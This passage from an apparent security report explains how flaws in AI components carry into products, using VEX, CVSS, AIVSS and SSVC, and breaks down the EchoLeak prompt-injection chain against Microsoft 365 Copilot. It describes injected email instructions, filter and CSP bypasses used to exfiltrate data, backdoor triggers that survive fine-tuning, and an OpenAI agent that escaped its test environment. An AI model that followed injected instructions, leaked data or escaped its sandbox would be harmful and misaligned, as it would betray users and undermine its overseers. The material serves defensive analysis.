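The CVE rules allow IDs for hosted services, and Microsoft has assigned them to flaws in Copilot and its cloud. But a provider usually runs the only copy of its service and repairs it in place. Customers have no version to look up and no patch to install, so the provider has less reason to publish a CVE record. If the flaw isn't known outside the company, no outsider will request an ID either.

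The July incident involved both hosted and installable software. OpenAI's agent escaped its test environment through a flaw in Artifactory, a JFrog program that companies can install to store software packages. Willison (2026) points out that the release notes for Artifactory 7.161.15 list eight CVEs credited to OpenAI. Other companies running Artifactory can compare their version with that one. Hugging Face's disclosure gives no CVE ID or version number for the two flaws in its own dataset system, but customers couldn't have used a version number because Hugging Face hosts that system itself.

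Customers then rely largely on what the provider publishes or has agreed by contract to disclose. Hugging Face was fairly open, but its account changed as it learned more. On 16 July it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customer data, and its later timeline identified the five datasets. That timeline covers about 17,600 actions that investigators could recover, so a statement that they found no evidence of tampering is limited by the records they had.

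OpenRouter notified customers who might be affected, but by 1 December it had not named the three providers it removed. A company that bought directly from one of those providers couldn't tell from the announcement that its prompts were at risk.

Customers can gather some evidence of leaks themselves by planting canary tokens in test prompts, and OpenRouter is adapting the method for regular checks. If someone uses a token, the customer knows that its prompts are leaking, even if the provider hasn't noticed. The customer can then replace any real credentials it has sent and move its requests to another host while the provider investigates.

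## Whether a flaw in a component affects the product

A company that hosts its own model can check which version of PyTorch it runs. Many security scanners do little more than this, but a product that contains a vulnerable version of a library isn't necessarily vulnerable itself. It may never run the faulty code, or may run it only on data that attackers can't influence. Scanners can also miss a vulnerable component because the product lists it under another name.

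### The conditions for inheriting a flaw

A product inherits a flaw from a component if all of these conditions hold:

1. The product contains the component.
2. Its copy is a vulnerable version, with the faulty code in it.
3. The product can run that code, a property known as reachability.
4. An attacker can control the input to the code well enough to trigger the flaw.
5. Nothing built into the product stops the attack.

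One working attack proves that a product is affected, because it meets every condition at once. Proving that the product is unaffected requires showing that a single condition fails on every route an attacker could use.

A supplier can publish a VEX statement to report whether a flaw in a component affects its product. CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023) explains that VEX gives the status of a product or component with respect to a vulnerability. "Not affected" means customers need to do nothing, and "affected" means the supplier recommends action. "Fixed" means this version contains a repair, and "under investigation" means the supplier doesn't know yet.

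A "not affected" statement can carry a machine-readable reason. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), a guide to these reasons, lists five, which match the conditions closely:

| Condition that fails | VEX justification | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the component | Component not present | A list of what the supplier actually shipped |
| Has the vulnerable code | Vulnerable code not present | The version, or a check of the built files |
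| Can run the code | Vulnerable code not in execute path | A search for every call to the code |
| Attacker controls the input | Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary | A trace of where the input comes from |
| Nothing stops the attack | Inline mitigations already exist | The safeguard's location and a test of it |

CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), a companion guide to use cases, illustrates the second justification with a company that ships the logging library Log4j in its product. Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in that library, doesn't affect the product because the company removed the vulnerable class, a unit of code, before shipping. A scanner that searches for Log4j by name would still flag the product.

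The documentation for DevGuard, a vulnerability management tool, rephrases the justifications as questions and advises answering them in this order, because the earlier justifications are stronger claims and easier to verify. Anyone with the product can check whether it contains a file, but it is hard to prove conclusively whether an attacker can influence an input, because that depends on how data moves through the whole product. A later release can also remove a mitigation, which makes the supplier's statement false without anyone noticing.

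SPDX's *VexJustificationType*, part of a standard for bills of materials, limits the fifth justification to built-in controls that prevent an adversary from exploiting the vulnerability, which is narrower than the justification's name suggests. A supplier therefore cannot call its product unaffected just because customers should put it behind a firewall, as Anyscale told users of Ray to do. It is unclear whether a sandbox qualifies, because the attacker may still run code inside it.

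Not all suppliers use the labels the same way. According to Docker's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)*, the company marks a flaw in its hardened container images as "inline mitigations already exist" when it has patched the code itself. It avoids "fixed" because scanners may not handle that status consistently. This probably gets the right result from a scanner, but a customer who reads the label literally will look for a safeguard around the vulnerable code, even though Docker has repaired it.

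CISA also allows only one status for each vulnerability in a given version of a product, which is awkward for products with many settings. If administrators of an assistant can switch on model uploads, one installation may be vulnerable while another running the same version is safe. A cautious supplier would mark the version "affected" and explain which setting makes it vulnerable.

A VEX statement is only its author's assertion about whether a flaw affects a product, and the absence of a statement does not show whether the product is affected. CISA (2023) describes the choice to issue one as a business decision for most suppliers.

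### One PyTorch flaw in three products

In PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1, CVE-2025-32434 let a crafted model file run code even when the protective weights_only setting was on. Suppose the makers of three hypothetical products read the CVE record on the same day.

The first product is a website that measures the accuracy of models its customers upload. Its server opens each file with PyTorch 2.5.1, with weights_only turned on. The website is affected because a stranger supplies the file, the server runs the flawed code on it, and nothing stops the attack. The maker needs to confirm the version on the running server, since the developers' list may be out of date, and find the line of code that opens uploads. A crafted file that only creates an empty file on a test server would show whether the attack works.

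Updating to 2.6.0 fixes the website. But if the website's code had explicitly turned weights_only off, the update wouldn't help, because the vulnerability would then be in that code.

The second product is a desktop program that sorts photographs. It includes PyTorch 2.5.1 but loads only its maker's weights, which are in safetensors, a format that holds numbers and their labels but no instructions. The program never calls the flawed loading function, so the maker can state that the vulnerable code is not in the execute path. To support this, the maker has to search the program and all the libraries it installs for calls to the function, including calls in rarely used features. A library might, for instance, fall back to an older file format when the safetensors file is missing.

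If the maker had kept its weights in the pickle format and relied only on having made the files itself, the justification would be that no adversary controls the input. That holds only as long as nobody can replace the file on the download server or the user's disk. Using safetensors gives better protection, because a replaced safetensors file still can't carry code.

The third product is a customer-service chatbot that sends customers' questions to a hosted model. The list of its installed packages doesn't include PyTorch, so the component is not present in the application. The model's host may well use PyTorch, though, and may open files that its own customers upload for fine-tuning. An attacker who broke in through such a file could read the chatbot's prompts.

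The chatbot's maker can't check from outside whether the flaw affects its product. The model's answers don't show which version the host runs, and sending the host a crafted file would mean attacking another company's computers. The maker has to ask whether the host ran a vulnerable version, whether the host used that version to open files from outsiders, and whether the machines that opened them also handled other customers' prompts. If the seller of the model passes requests to another company, that company has to answer too.

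| Condition | Accuracy website | Photograph program | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains PyTorch | Yes | Yes | The application doesn't; the host may |
| Has a vulnerable version | Yes | Yes | Only the host knows |
| Can run the flawed code | Yes | No | Only the host knows |
| Attacker controls the file | Yes | No | Only the host knows |
| Nothing stops the attack | Yes | Not relevant | Only the host knows |
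| Status | Affected | Not affected | Application not affected; service under investigation |

### Static and runtime reachability analysis

The photograph program's maker could search for calls by hand, but a large product may contain hundreds of libraries. Reachability tools automate the search in two ways.

Static analysis examines code without running it. The analysis tool builds a call graph, a map of which functions call which others, and looks for a path to the vulnerable function from the places where the product starts or receives data. It can examine features that nobody has used yet, but it can also report paths that never occur in practice, for example because they require two settings that cannot be used together.

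Runtime analysis records which libraries the product loads or which functions it calls while running. A recorded call proves that the code runs, but the absence of a call is much weaker evidence that it never runs, because the analysis covers only the period of observation. For example, a month of monitoring might miss code that runs only when a user restores a backup from an old version.

Either kind of tool must be told which function is vulnerable before it can look for calls to it. A CVE record doesn't have to name the function, so someone may have to identify it from the fix. At the CVE Program's July 2026 forum, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys asked for more information on how attackers can reach a vulnerability, according to the program's notes.

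Neither method alone establishes that an attacker controls the input. This makes percentages of "reachable" alerts hard to compare. Take an invented product with 200 alerts about its libraries:

| What the tool counts | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The product loads the library | 120 | 60% |
| The call graph has a path to the vulnerable function | 50 | 25% |
| The function ran during a week of tests | 16 | 8% |
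| The function ran on input that an outsider can control | 6 | 3% |

A tool's seller could call any of these alerts reachable. The 8% also depends on the tests, and less thorough ones would have made the product look safer. A buyer comparing two tools therefore needs to know what each one counts as reachable and how many real vulnerabilities it wrongly dismisses.

### Code that reachability tools miss

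Several features of AI software make these tools less reliable. One is dynamic loading, in which a program decides while running which code to load. An inference server may read the name of a model's architecture from a configuration file and then load the matching code. A static tool may find no path to that code, because the name appears only in the file. Some models also come with their own Python code, which the loading program downloads and runs if the operator allows it. That code isn't in the product when the tool scans the product. In both cases, downloading a new model can change whether a flaw affects the product, even though the product's own code stays the same.

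Native code is a second difficulty. PyTorch's Python functions call compiled code for most of the arithmetic, and much of that code runs on the GPU. A tool that reads only Python cannot trace what happens inside the compiled code. Which GPU routine runs can depend on the chip, the number format and the size of the data, so tests on a developer's laptop may never run a vulnerable routine that runs constantly in production. The supplier can test with the same hardware and settings as its customers, or check whether the compiled files contain the routine. If it can do neither, it should assume that the product can run the routine.

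Agents are harder still, because the model chooses which tools to call based on text that an attacker may have written. Suppose the office assistant has a tool for converting old document formats, and the logs show that the model hasn't used it for three months. A stranger's email could get the model to use it tomorrow on an attached file. Past requests are therefore poor evidence of what an attacker could ask for.

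It is safer to count every tool the model has permission to call as reachable, and to assume that an attacker can influence the arguments. If the agent can write and run its own code, the same goes for every package installed where that code runs, including those the product's own code never uses. Removing an unused package or permission takes little effort and supports a much stronger VEX statement than months of logs showing that it was never used.

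### Flaws inherited from another model

Companies often adapt a model before they use it. They may fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples) or quantise it (store each weight with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware). Most then add a system prompt and filters. A flaw in the original model may remain after all these changes.

The conditions under which a product inherits a flaw from a code component apply only partly to models. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a scanner can't recognise the new file by the original's digital fingerprint. A model also has no vulnerable function to look for. To find out whether a flaw in the original model affects its product, the company needs a record of which model it started from, and then it has to test the adapted model's behaviour.

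Backdoors are the clearest example of a product inheriting a component's flaw. Suppose a company takes the model described earlier, which approves any invoice containing a certain phrase, and fine-tunes it on 5,000 of its own invoices. If none of them contains the phrase, the training does little to stop the model from responding to it. The backdoor might fade by accident, but the company shouldn't count on that. The company can test for the backdoor only if it knows the phrase, so a laboratory that withholds the phrase to avoid helping attackers also prevents its users from checking whether their adapted models still have the backdoor.

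Adapting a model can make it more vulnerable to jailbreaks. A model learns to refuse harmful requests during training, and further training can weaken those refusals even if the new examples are harmless. The adapted model may therefore comply with prompts that the original refused, so the original supplier's test results don't apply to it. The adapted model will also remain somewhat vulnerable to prompt injection, and the company needs to measure how often attacks succeed in its own product.

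Quantisation rounds a model's weights, and the small errors can change a close decision. An attack prompt that narrowly failed against the original model might succeed against the quantised one, or the reverse. A malicious publisher could also prepare weights that behave well at full precision and badly after rounding. Tests should therefore use the exact file that the product runs.

System prompts and filters count as mitigations, but few would justify the VEX label, because attackers can reword a blocked prompt and try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures, which usually makes success more likely.

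Supporting a "not affected" claim by testing would take many trials. An attack with a 1% success rate would fail 300 times in a row about 5% of the time, so a supplier that sees no successes in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%, and only for the attacks it tried. If the supplier removes the model's permission to send mail, an injected instruction cannot make it send any, however often the attacker tries. The supplier could reasonably describe that as a built-in mitigation against this harm.

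### The Supplier ADP pilot

A supplier that has worked out whether a flaw affects its product usually publishes the answer on its own website, but many customers and scanners check only the upstream CVE record. The CVE Program's *Supplier ADP (SADP) Pilot* (2026) describes a test that year in which suppliers added their answers to the upstream record. They did this as Authorized Data Publishers (ADPs), which are organisations allowed to add information to CVE records they didn't write.

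In the tokenizer case described earlier, the chat application's supplier could add a section to the library's CVE record. There, the supplier would name the application, state that it depends on the library, and either give its status or link to a VEX file. The supplier could also add its own severity score. The CVE program expects such sections to differ from the upstream supplier's, since a different use of the library changes what the flaw can do. But a supplier that denies the vulnerability exists has to use the dispute process.

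The six suppliers in the pilot were Cisco, HeroDevs, Microsoft, Oracle, Red Hat and Siemens. They began adding information to live records on 1 April 2026, in a phase due to end on 31 July. The unfinished list of what each supplier would cover includes .NET 6, the browser Chromium and Red Hat's packages, but no AI library or model, so the scheme's value for AI products is untested.

Siemens' *Increasing Vulnerability Transparency with Supplier-ADP* gives the example of CVE-2025-2884, a flaw in TPM 2.0, a specification for chips that protect keys and passwords. Some Siemens products inherit the flaw. Siemens had already published an advisory, and people who read only the CVE record can now see it too. So far the company adds only affected products to CVE records, which should help scanners find more real problems. It plans to add unaffected products later and expects this to reduce false alarms.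 Until then, its entries do little to spare people unnecessary investigation, the goal the CVE Program stresses most.

That goal also depends on scanners reading the new sections. The program listed this as an open question, along with how to manage the information if thousands of suppliers join. In October 2025 the CVE Board also discussed the concern that users who saw other companies' products in a record would send their questions to the upstream project, such as curl, which has a small team. The program planned a formal review for August, but the CVE Board minutes of 19 August and 2 September record no decision on whether to continue.

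### Matching records to products

All of this assumes that somebody can match an upstream record to the products that contain the component. At the July forum, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat described why that often fails. Suppliers name the same component differently, identifiers are incomplete, and one upstream project may appear in many downstream components. Poor matches cause false alarms, which people have to sort out by hand. Docker, for example, uses "component not present" in cases where a scanner matched a CVE to a different package by name.

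Olandt recommended package URLs (PURLs), standard strings that identify a package by its type, name and version. If a supplier records the upstream source as a PURL in its bill of materials, a tool can search for that exact source. This would help with AI libraries, except where a project ships a "latest" tag, which identifies different code from one week to the next.

Large suppliers can have the same difficulty internally. Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA told the forum that when findings arrive in large numbers, it is hard even to identify the right product or engineering team for each one.

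NIST's National Vulnerability Database, one of the main sources of matching data, aimed to enrich every CVE record with details such as severity scores and lists of affected products. On 15 April 2026, NIST limited this work to records that meet its priority criteria, such as those for flaws that attackers are known to exploit. NIST (2026) explains that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 and were nearly a third higher in early 2026 than a year before. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind.

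The other records still appear in the database, but NIST doesn't schedule them for enrichment. It also moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 into this group. Users can request enrichment by email, which NIST will do as resources allow. NIST no longer routinely adds its own severity score where the CNA has provided one, so second scores like the one for GitLab's prompt injection flaw will become rarer.

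For a company that uses a little-known AI library, the missing product list is probably the bigger loss. A scanner that relies on NIST's lists may find no match and report nothing, and the company could wrongly conclude that it is unaffected. CNAs can supply the product data themselves, but its quality varies. In September, CISA published a plan to improve it. Starks (2026) reported in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that experts were sceptical, partly because the plan did not address software identifiers.

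### When updating costs less than investigating

At the July forum, Chris Nims of the bank Capital One objected that engineers may spend more time deciding whether a flaw is exploitable than they would need to fix it. His team writes fixes with AI and releases software often, so fixes reach customers quickly. People review every fix, but about 80% of those he discussed needed no changes.

Installing an ordinary library update is often better than first working out whether the flaw affects the product. For example, the maker of a photograph program could spend days searching for calls to a flawed PyTorch function, and would have to repeat part of the search for each release. Moving to PyTorch 2.6.0 might take an afternoon. A mistake in the analysis would also leave customers exposed, whereas an unnecessary update usually does little harm.

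Updates can also be disruptive and take a lot of work, especially for AI products. The safer default in PyTorch 2.6, for example, can stop a program from opening its old model files until someone changes the code. A new PyTorch version may require different GPU software, and the company then has to check that its model still gives the same answers at the same speed. Replacing the model means repeating most of its safety tests. Customers who buy industrial equipment from Siemens may have to stop a production line to install an update. Customers of a hosted model can't install a fix themselves and depend on the provider to do it.

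A sensible policy is to update without much debate when an update takes little work and is easy to reverse, and to investigate when it isn't, or when no fix exists. Even a prompt update doesn't always resolve the problem. The CVE Board's September minutes record the concern that instructions for fixing a flaw may not be enough when further investigation is needed. The accuracy website ran PyTorch 2.5.1 on strangers' files until it updated, so its maker still has to find out whether any of those files was malicious. If the maker can't rule that out, they should replace any passwords or keys the server held.

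## How severity changes between a component and a product

A supplier whose product inherits a flaw from a library has to decide how severe the flaw is in that product. The CVE record may include a severity score, but whoever scored the flaw usually knew nothing about the product. Fewer people may be able to reach the flaw in the product than the scorer assumed, or a successful attacker may be able to steal far more.

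### How CVSS builds a score

FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports incident response teams, owns the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The CVSS Base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much harm follows. For each metric, an analyst picks one of a few values and records it as a short code. For example, AV:N means the attack vector is the network, and C:H means a high loss of confidentiality.

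The Base score covers only characteristics that stay the same over time and in every deployment, but the harm from a library flaw depends on the product around it. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide*, analysts therefore score a library flaw for the reasonable worst case and recalculate the score for each product that uses the library. The reasonable worst case excludes configurations in which someone has disabled a security feature or gone against the supplier's documentation. Anyscale could use this rule to argue that Ray clusters open to the internet shouldn't determine the score for all users.

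Suppliers and users can adjust a score with Environmental metrics, which replace the Base values with ones that fit a deployment, and Threat metrics, which reflect known attacks. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends using both. NVD's scores include neither, so anyone who relies on them has to make these adjustments themselves.

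### Rescoring a loader flaw

Suppose a flaw in a model loader lets anyone on the network run code without logging in. Its vector is AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H. S:U means that the harm stays within the vulnerable component's own area of control. One product contains the same loader, but only an administrator working on the machine itself can reach it. Two values change:

| Metric | Component | Product |
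|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network, 0.85 | Local, 0.55 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low, 0.77 | Low, 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None, 0.85 | High, 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | None, 0.85 | None, 0.85 |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability (C, I, A) | High, 0.56 each | High, 0.56 each |

NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives these formulas for a flaw with unchanged scope:

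Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Score = Impact + Exploitability, with a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

The component and the product have the same impact score, 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87. The component's exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, so its total is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8 (critical). The product's exploitability is 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.27 × 0.85 = 0.80, so its total is 6.67, which rounds up to 6.7 (medium).

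The 6.7 score applies if the administrator manages the AI application but doesn't already control the whole machine. FIRST tells analysts to count only what an attacker gains from a flaw. Someone who can already run any code on the machine gains very little from this one, so the impact values should drop too.

The lower score doesn't always change what the supplier's customers must do. According to FIRST, merchants that process credit cards must show that none of their systems has a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or more, so a merchant would have to deal with this flaw at either score.

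### When the product makes a flaw worse

FIRST's guide compares two flaws that leak the same administrator password. In the first, a stranger gets the password from a web server, but the analyst doesn't know whether the stranger can use it anywhere. The analyst therefore counts only the loss of confidentiality, and the flaw scores 7.5. In the second, the attacker already has an ordinary account on the machine and can use the password to log in again as the administrator. This flaw scores 7.8, even though fewer people can exploit it, because the password gives the attacker full control.

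A product can give attackers an opportunity that the component alone does not. Suppose a command-line program that converts documents copies its settings into a file that any account on the same computer can read. The settings are usually trivial, such as a page size. The flaw scores 3.3 (low), with AV:L, PR:L, C:L and no effect on integrity or availability.

A public chatbot then uses the converter. It runs each visitor's session under a separate account on one server, and its developer puts the key to the document store in the converter's settings. Anyone who opens a chat can now read the key, so the values become AV:N, PR:N and C:H, and the score rises to 7.5. If the key also lets a visitor alter the stored documents, integrity becomes high and the score reaches 9.1. The converter's code has not changed, and its published score of 3.3 is reasonable for the way most people use it. But a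 team that relies on that score and patches only high and critical flaws would leave this one open.

### Harm beyond the vulnerable system

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* uses two sets of impact ratings to replace Scope, the single metric in version 3.1 for whether harm spreads beyond the vulnerable component. VC, VI and VA describe harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system. SC, SI and SA describe the same kinds of harm to subsequent systems, which are any others the attack affects.

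The separation is useful when a model can act through tools. Suppose a stranger's email makes the office assistant send a false payment instruction to the accounts system. The assistant keeps running and its own data may be intact, so the ratings for the vulnerable system could be low or none. The serious harm is to the integrity of the accounts system, which is rated under SI. OWASP advises assessors to consider every system a compromised agent can reach through its tools, delegated tasks and messages to other agents.

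Assessors still have to decide where one system ends and the next begins, and OWASP's examples differ. In one, an attacker takes over an agent and infects the internal systems connected to it, which OWASP rates as subsequent systems. In another, false data makes an agent shut down a city's water supply. OWASP counts that harm against the vulnerable system and records no harm to subsequent systems, although elsewhere it describes the waterworks as "downstream". A supplier that publishes a score should therefore state which systems it treated as its own.

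### What AIVSS adds

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with a CVSS 4.0 Base score and raises it according to what the agent can do. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current version, 0.8, on 19 March. An assessor gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors:

- acting without human approval
- the power of its tools
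- control through natural language
- use of context
- unpredictability
- opacity
- memory across sessions
- changing identity
- work with other agents
- ability to modify itself

The sum of the ten factors, *F*, determines how much of the gap between the CVSS score and 10 the system fills:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (*F* / 10) × *T*

AIVSS = (CVSS + Uplift) × *M*

*T* is 1.00 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* is 1.00 with weak or no mitigations, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

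One of OWASP's examples is a prompt injection that gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. Its CVSS score is 2.1. With factors totalling 6.5 and *T* at 0.97, the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, which raises the final score to 7.1, or high. OWASP concludes that when the uplift makes up most of the score, limiting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory will reduce the risk more than patching the original flaw, and this is good advice whether or not the score is right.

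AIVSS separates serious flaws from minor ones less well than CVSS does. CVSS spreads OWASP's ten examples from low to critical, whereas AIVSS rates seven critical and three high. Without mitigations, a flaw with a working demonstration scores 7.3 in an agent whose factors total 7.5, even if CVSS scores it 0.1. Every such flaw is therefore rated at least high. AIVSS can also count tools twice, once in the harm to subsequent systems and again in the uplift.

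Mitigations can instead lower the score. In OWASP's example of a compromised library, strong mitigations would multiply the AIVSS score by 0.67, reducing it from 9.7 to 6.5. That is below the library's CVSS score of 9.3, even though OWASP calls the CVSS score a floor. OWASP describes the 0.67 multiplier as provisional, pending evidence from real deployments. It also warns against averaging scores or ranking 9.7 above 9.4, because equal differences in score don't represent equal differences in harm.

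The formula has changed between versions. An earlier draft, OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, multiplied nine AI-specific ratings together, so a zero for any one of them would have made the result zero regardless of the other eight. Version 0.5 averaged the CVSS score with the sum of the agent factors.

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) tested whether different people reach the same result with version 0.5. They studied threats to Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets AI shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. Eight raters from universities and industry each chose CVSS values and agent factors for 15 of 25 threats, and the researchers calculated severity bands from those choices. The bands matched the original rater's in 111 of 120 ratings (92.5%).

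That agreement is encouraging, but it may be partly because most threats fell into the same band. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.98). The researchers also told raters which architecture to assume, a choice that can cause disagreement outside a study. For example, reusing a payment authorisation scored 6.3 with one agent and 6.7 with several that could act at once.

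The result doesn't carry over to version 0.8. One threat in the study had a CVSS score of 8.3 and factors totalling 6.5. Version 0.5 gives it a score of 7.2 (high), while version 0.8 gives it 9.4 (critical). Raters who agree on every input can therefore reach different severity bands if they use different versions.

### Decisions and forecasts

A severity score doesn't tell a security team what to do. The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the number with a decision tree. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, describe the version that CISA developed for US government bodies and critical infrastructure:

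| Decision point | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Are attackers exploiting the flaw? | No evidence, public demonstration, active attacks |
| How much control does an attacker gain? | Partial, total |
| Can an attacker automate the attack? | No, yes |
| How much would the organisation's mission and people's well-being suffer? | Low, medium, high |

The answers lead to one of four outcomes. Track and Track* mean fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, with closer monitoring for Track*. Attend means fixing it sooner, and Act means fixing it as soon as possible.

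Much of the adjustment from a component's flaw to a particular product comes from the last question. A research demonstration and a hospital's triage tool could contain the same vulnerable loader and have the same answers to the first three questions, but the hospital would have more reason to act quickly. The CVE Program recommends that AI companies in its researcher pilot attempt an SSVC analysis for the flaws they find, though CNAs don't commonly supply one. An AI company can probably answer the questions about attacks and technical control, but it can't know what every user's mission depends on. OWASP is also drafting an SSVC approach for agents, to use alongside AIVSS.

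The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability somewhere in the next 30 days. It is updated daily using data such as the vulnerability's age, its description, online mentions and published exploit code. It doesn't factor in the harm an exploit would do or any product's defences, so a library flaw has the same EPSS score in the accuracy website, which opens strangers' files, as in a program that never runs the vulnerable code. EPSS only scores vulnerabilities with CVE IDs, so it doesn't cover a flaw in a company's private assistant.

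Koscinski and colleagues compared CVSS, SSVC, EPSS and a fourth system on 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed over four months. The systems agreed very little. Some disagreement is reasonable, since a severe flaw may attract no attackers, but this much disagreement means the choice of system largely determines which flaws a team fixes first.

The study also found that fewer than 20% of the flaws CISA listed as known to be exploited had ever had an EPSS score above 50% before they were listed. That threshold is high, because a 10% chance of attack within a month may already justify a quick fix. Still, a team that waited for a score above 50% before fixing these flaws would usually have waited too long.

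### Where scores fit AI components badly

CVSS has no place to record that an attack on a model works in 3% of attempts. In version 3.1, an analyst can only rate the attack's complexity as low or high. FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker knows the target's weaknesses and default defences, so a prompt that takes a week to find but then works every time shouldn't get a lower score because of that week. But neither rating describes an attack well when the best known prompt still fails 97 times in 100.

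In AIVSS, unpredictability can only raise the score, so an agent may score higher if an attack on it succeeds occasionally than if it succeeds every time. A supplier can avoid this problem by publishing the success rate, the number of attempts and the model version next to the score. Readers will also need the success rate to calculate the chance that an attack gets through several components. A hosted model's supplier can change that rate overnight by replacing the model.

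Permissions change even more often. Suppose an assistant can only read documents, a person approves everything it does, and its agent factors total 3. A flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0 and a working demonstration scores 6.5 under AIVSS, which is medium. The company then lets the assistant change files and databases without approval. Two factors rise from 0 to 1, raising the score to 7.4, which is high. The CVSS score may need to rise as well, because the attacker can now damage more systems. The vulnerable component hasn't changed, so no new CVE record or scanner alert will prompt a reassessment. The company has to rescore known flaws whenever it grants the model a new permission.

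Some harmful behaviour can't get a useful CVSS score. NVD doesn't score flaws that have no effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Beyond CVSS* (Barlow, 2026), written for the bug-bounty company Intigriti, gives the example of a shop's chatbot. CVSS can score a prompt injection that makes the chatbot reveal another customer's order, but it has nothing to measure when the chatbot produces hateful language on request, even though this may seriously damage the shop.

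Barlow proposes that each company write its own severity table for such cases, based on the type of harm, the audience, how many people could see the output and the worst outcome for that company. A hateful sentence would rate higher in an advertisement for a children's book than on an internal page. Intigriti sells help with these tables, but the argument is sound. Microsoft likewise excludes harmful content from the severity ratings in its AI bug bar. With company-specific tables, however, one company's "critical" may be another's "low", so customers can't use the ratings to compare suppliers' products.

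## Attacks that pass through several components

A severity score describes one vulnerability, but some attacks on AI products work only because several defences fail in turn. These defences may be in different components from different suppliers. Investigators often look for a single root cause, although any of several repairs could have stopped the attack.

### EchoLeak stage by stage

EchoLeak was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's mail and documents. An outsider could steal internal information by sending one email, and nobody at the company had to click on anything. Researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs built a working version in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft fixed its servers in May and published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June. There was no evidence that criminals had used it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and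 Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public accounts.

The attacker's email contained instructions for Copilot, phrased as an ordinary request to the employee who received it. Microsoft's classifier for catching prompt injections missed this one. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot's search retrieved the email along with internal files and put them all in one prompt. The model then followed the email's instructions and wrote sensitive details into a web address on the attacker's server.

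At that point nothing had left the company. Copilot's output filter removed links to outside sites, but only if they were written in the usual form in Markdown, a notation for formatting text. The attacker had the model use a less common form, which lists the link's address further down. The employee would still have had to click the link, so the attacker had the model produce an image instead, which the chat window loads automatically.

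The remaining defence was a Content Security Policy (CSP), which lists the domains from which a browser may load content. The attacker's domain wasn't on Copilot's list, but a Microsoft Teams domain was, and a Teams preview service would fetch any address passed to it. The chat window sent its image request to Teams, and Teams then requested the attacker's address, which contained the stolen data.

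| Stage | Component | Defence that failed | Fix that would have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Prompt-injection classifier | It missed instructions phrased for a human reader | Catching this wording, though a new wording might get through |
| Copilot retrieves the email | Document search | Nothing kept outside mail apart from internal files | Answering internal questions from internal sources only |
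| The model puts the secret in an address | Model | It didn't reliably treat the email as mere data | No reliable fix; labelling outside text may help |
| The address stays in the answer | Output filter | It recognised only one form of link | Removing all unapproved addresses, however written |
| The chat window loads the image | Chat display | It loaded images without asking | Not loading images, though a clicked link would still leak data |
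| Teams fetches the address | CSP and Teams preview service | An approved domain would fetch any address | Taking the service off the list or limiting what it fetches |

The attacker also told Copilot not to mention the email. This helped to hide the theft, but the data would have leaked without it.

Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments, so their matching of defences to stages is theoretical, and it is inconsistent in one place. They write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses outside emails to answer questions about internal projects, but their table lists a similar defence as failing against the final leak. The first claim is correct about this chain, because an email that never enters the prompt can't instruct the model.

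EchoLeak has a single CVE ID, although Microsoft could have fixed the output filter and the Teams service separately. This is probably because neither did any harm alone. A preview service is supposed to fetch addresses, and a link that the filter misses is harmless until the model puts a secret in it.

The weakness type in the record has changed from command injection (CWE-77), listed in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), to CWE-74, listed in the newer copy from GCVE (2025). CWE-74 is a broader class in which one component's output contains something that a downstream component misinterprets. It applies equally well to the prompt that Copilot passes to the model and to the answer that Copilot passes to the chat window.

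### SearchLeak and ordinary web flaws

A year later, Microsoft had to repair a similar chain in the search feature of Copilot's enterprise version. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes three flaws that together let an attacker steal data when an employee clicked one link:

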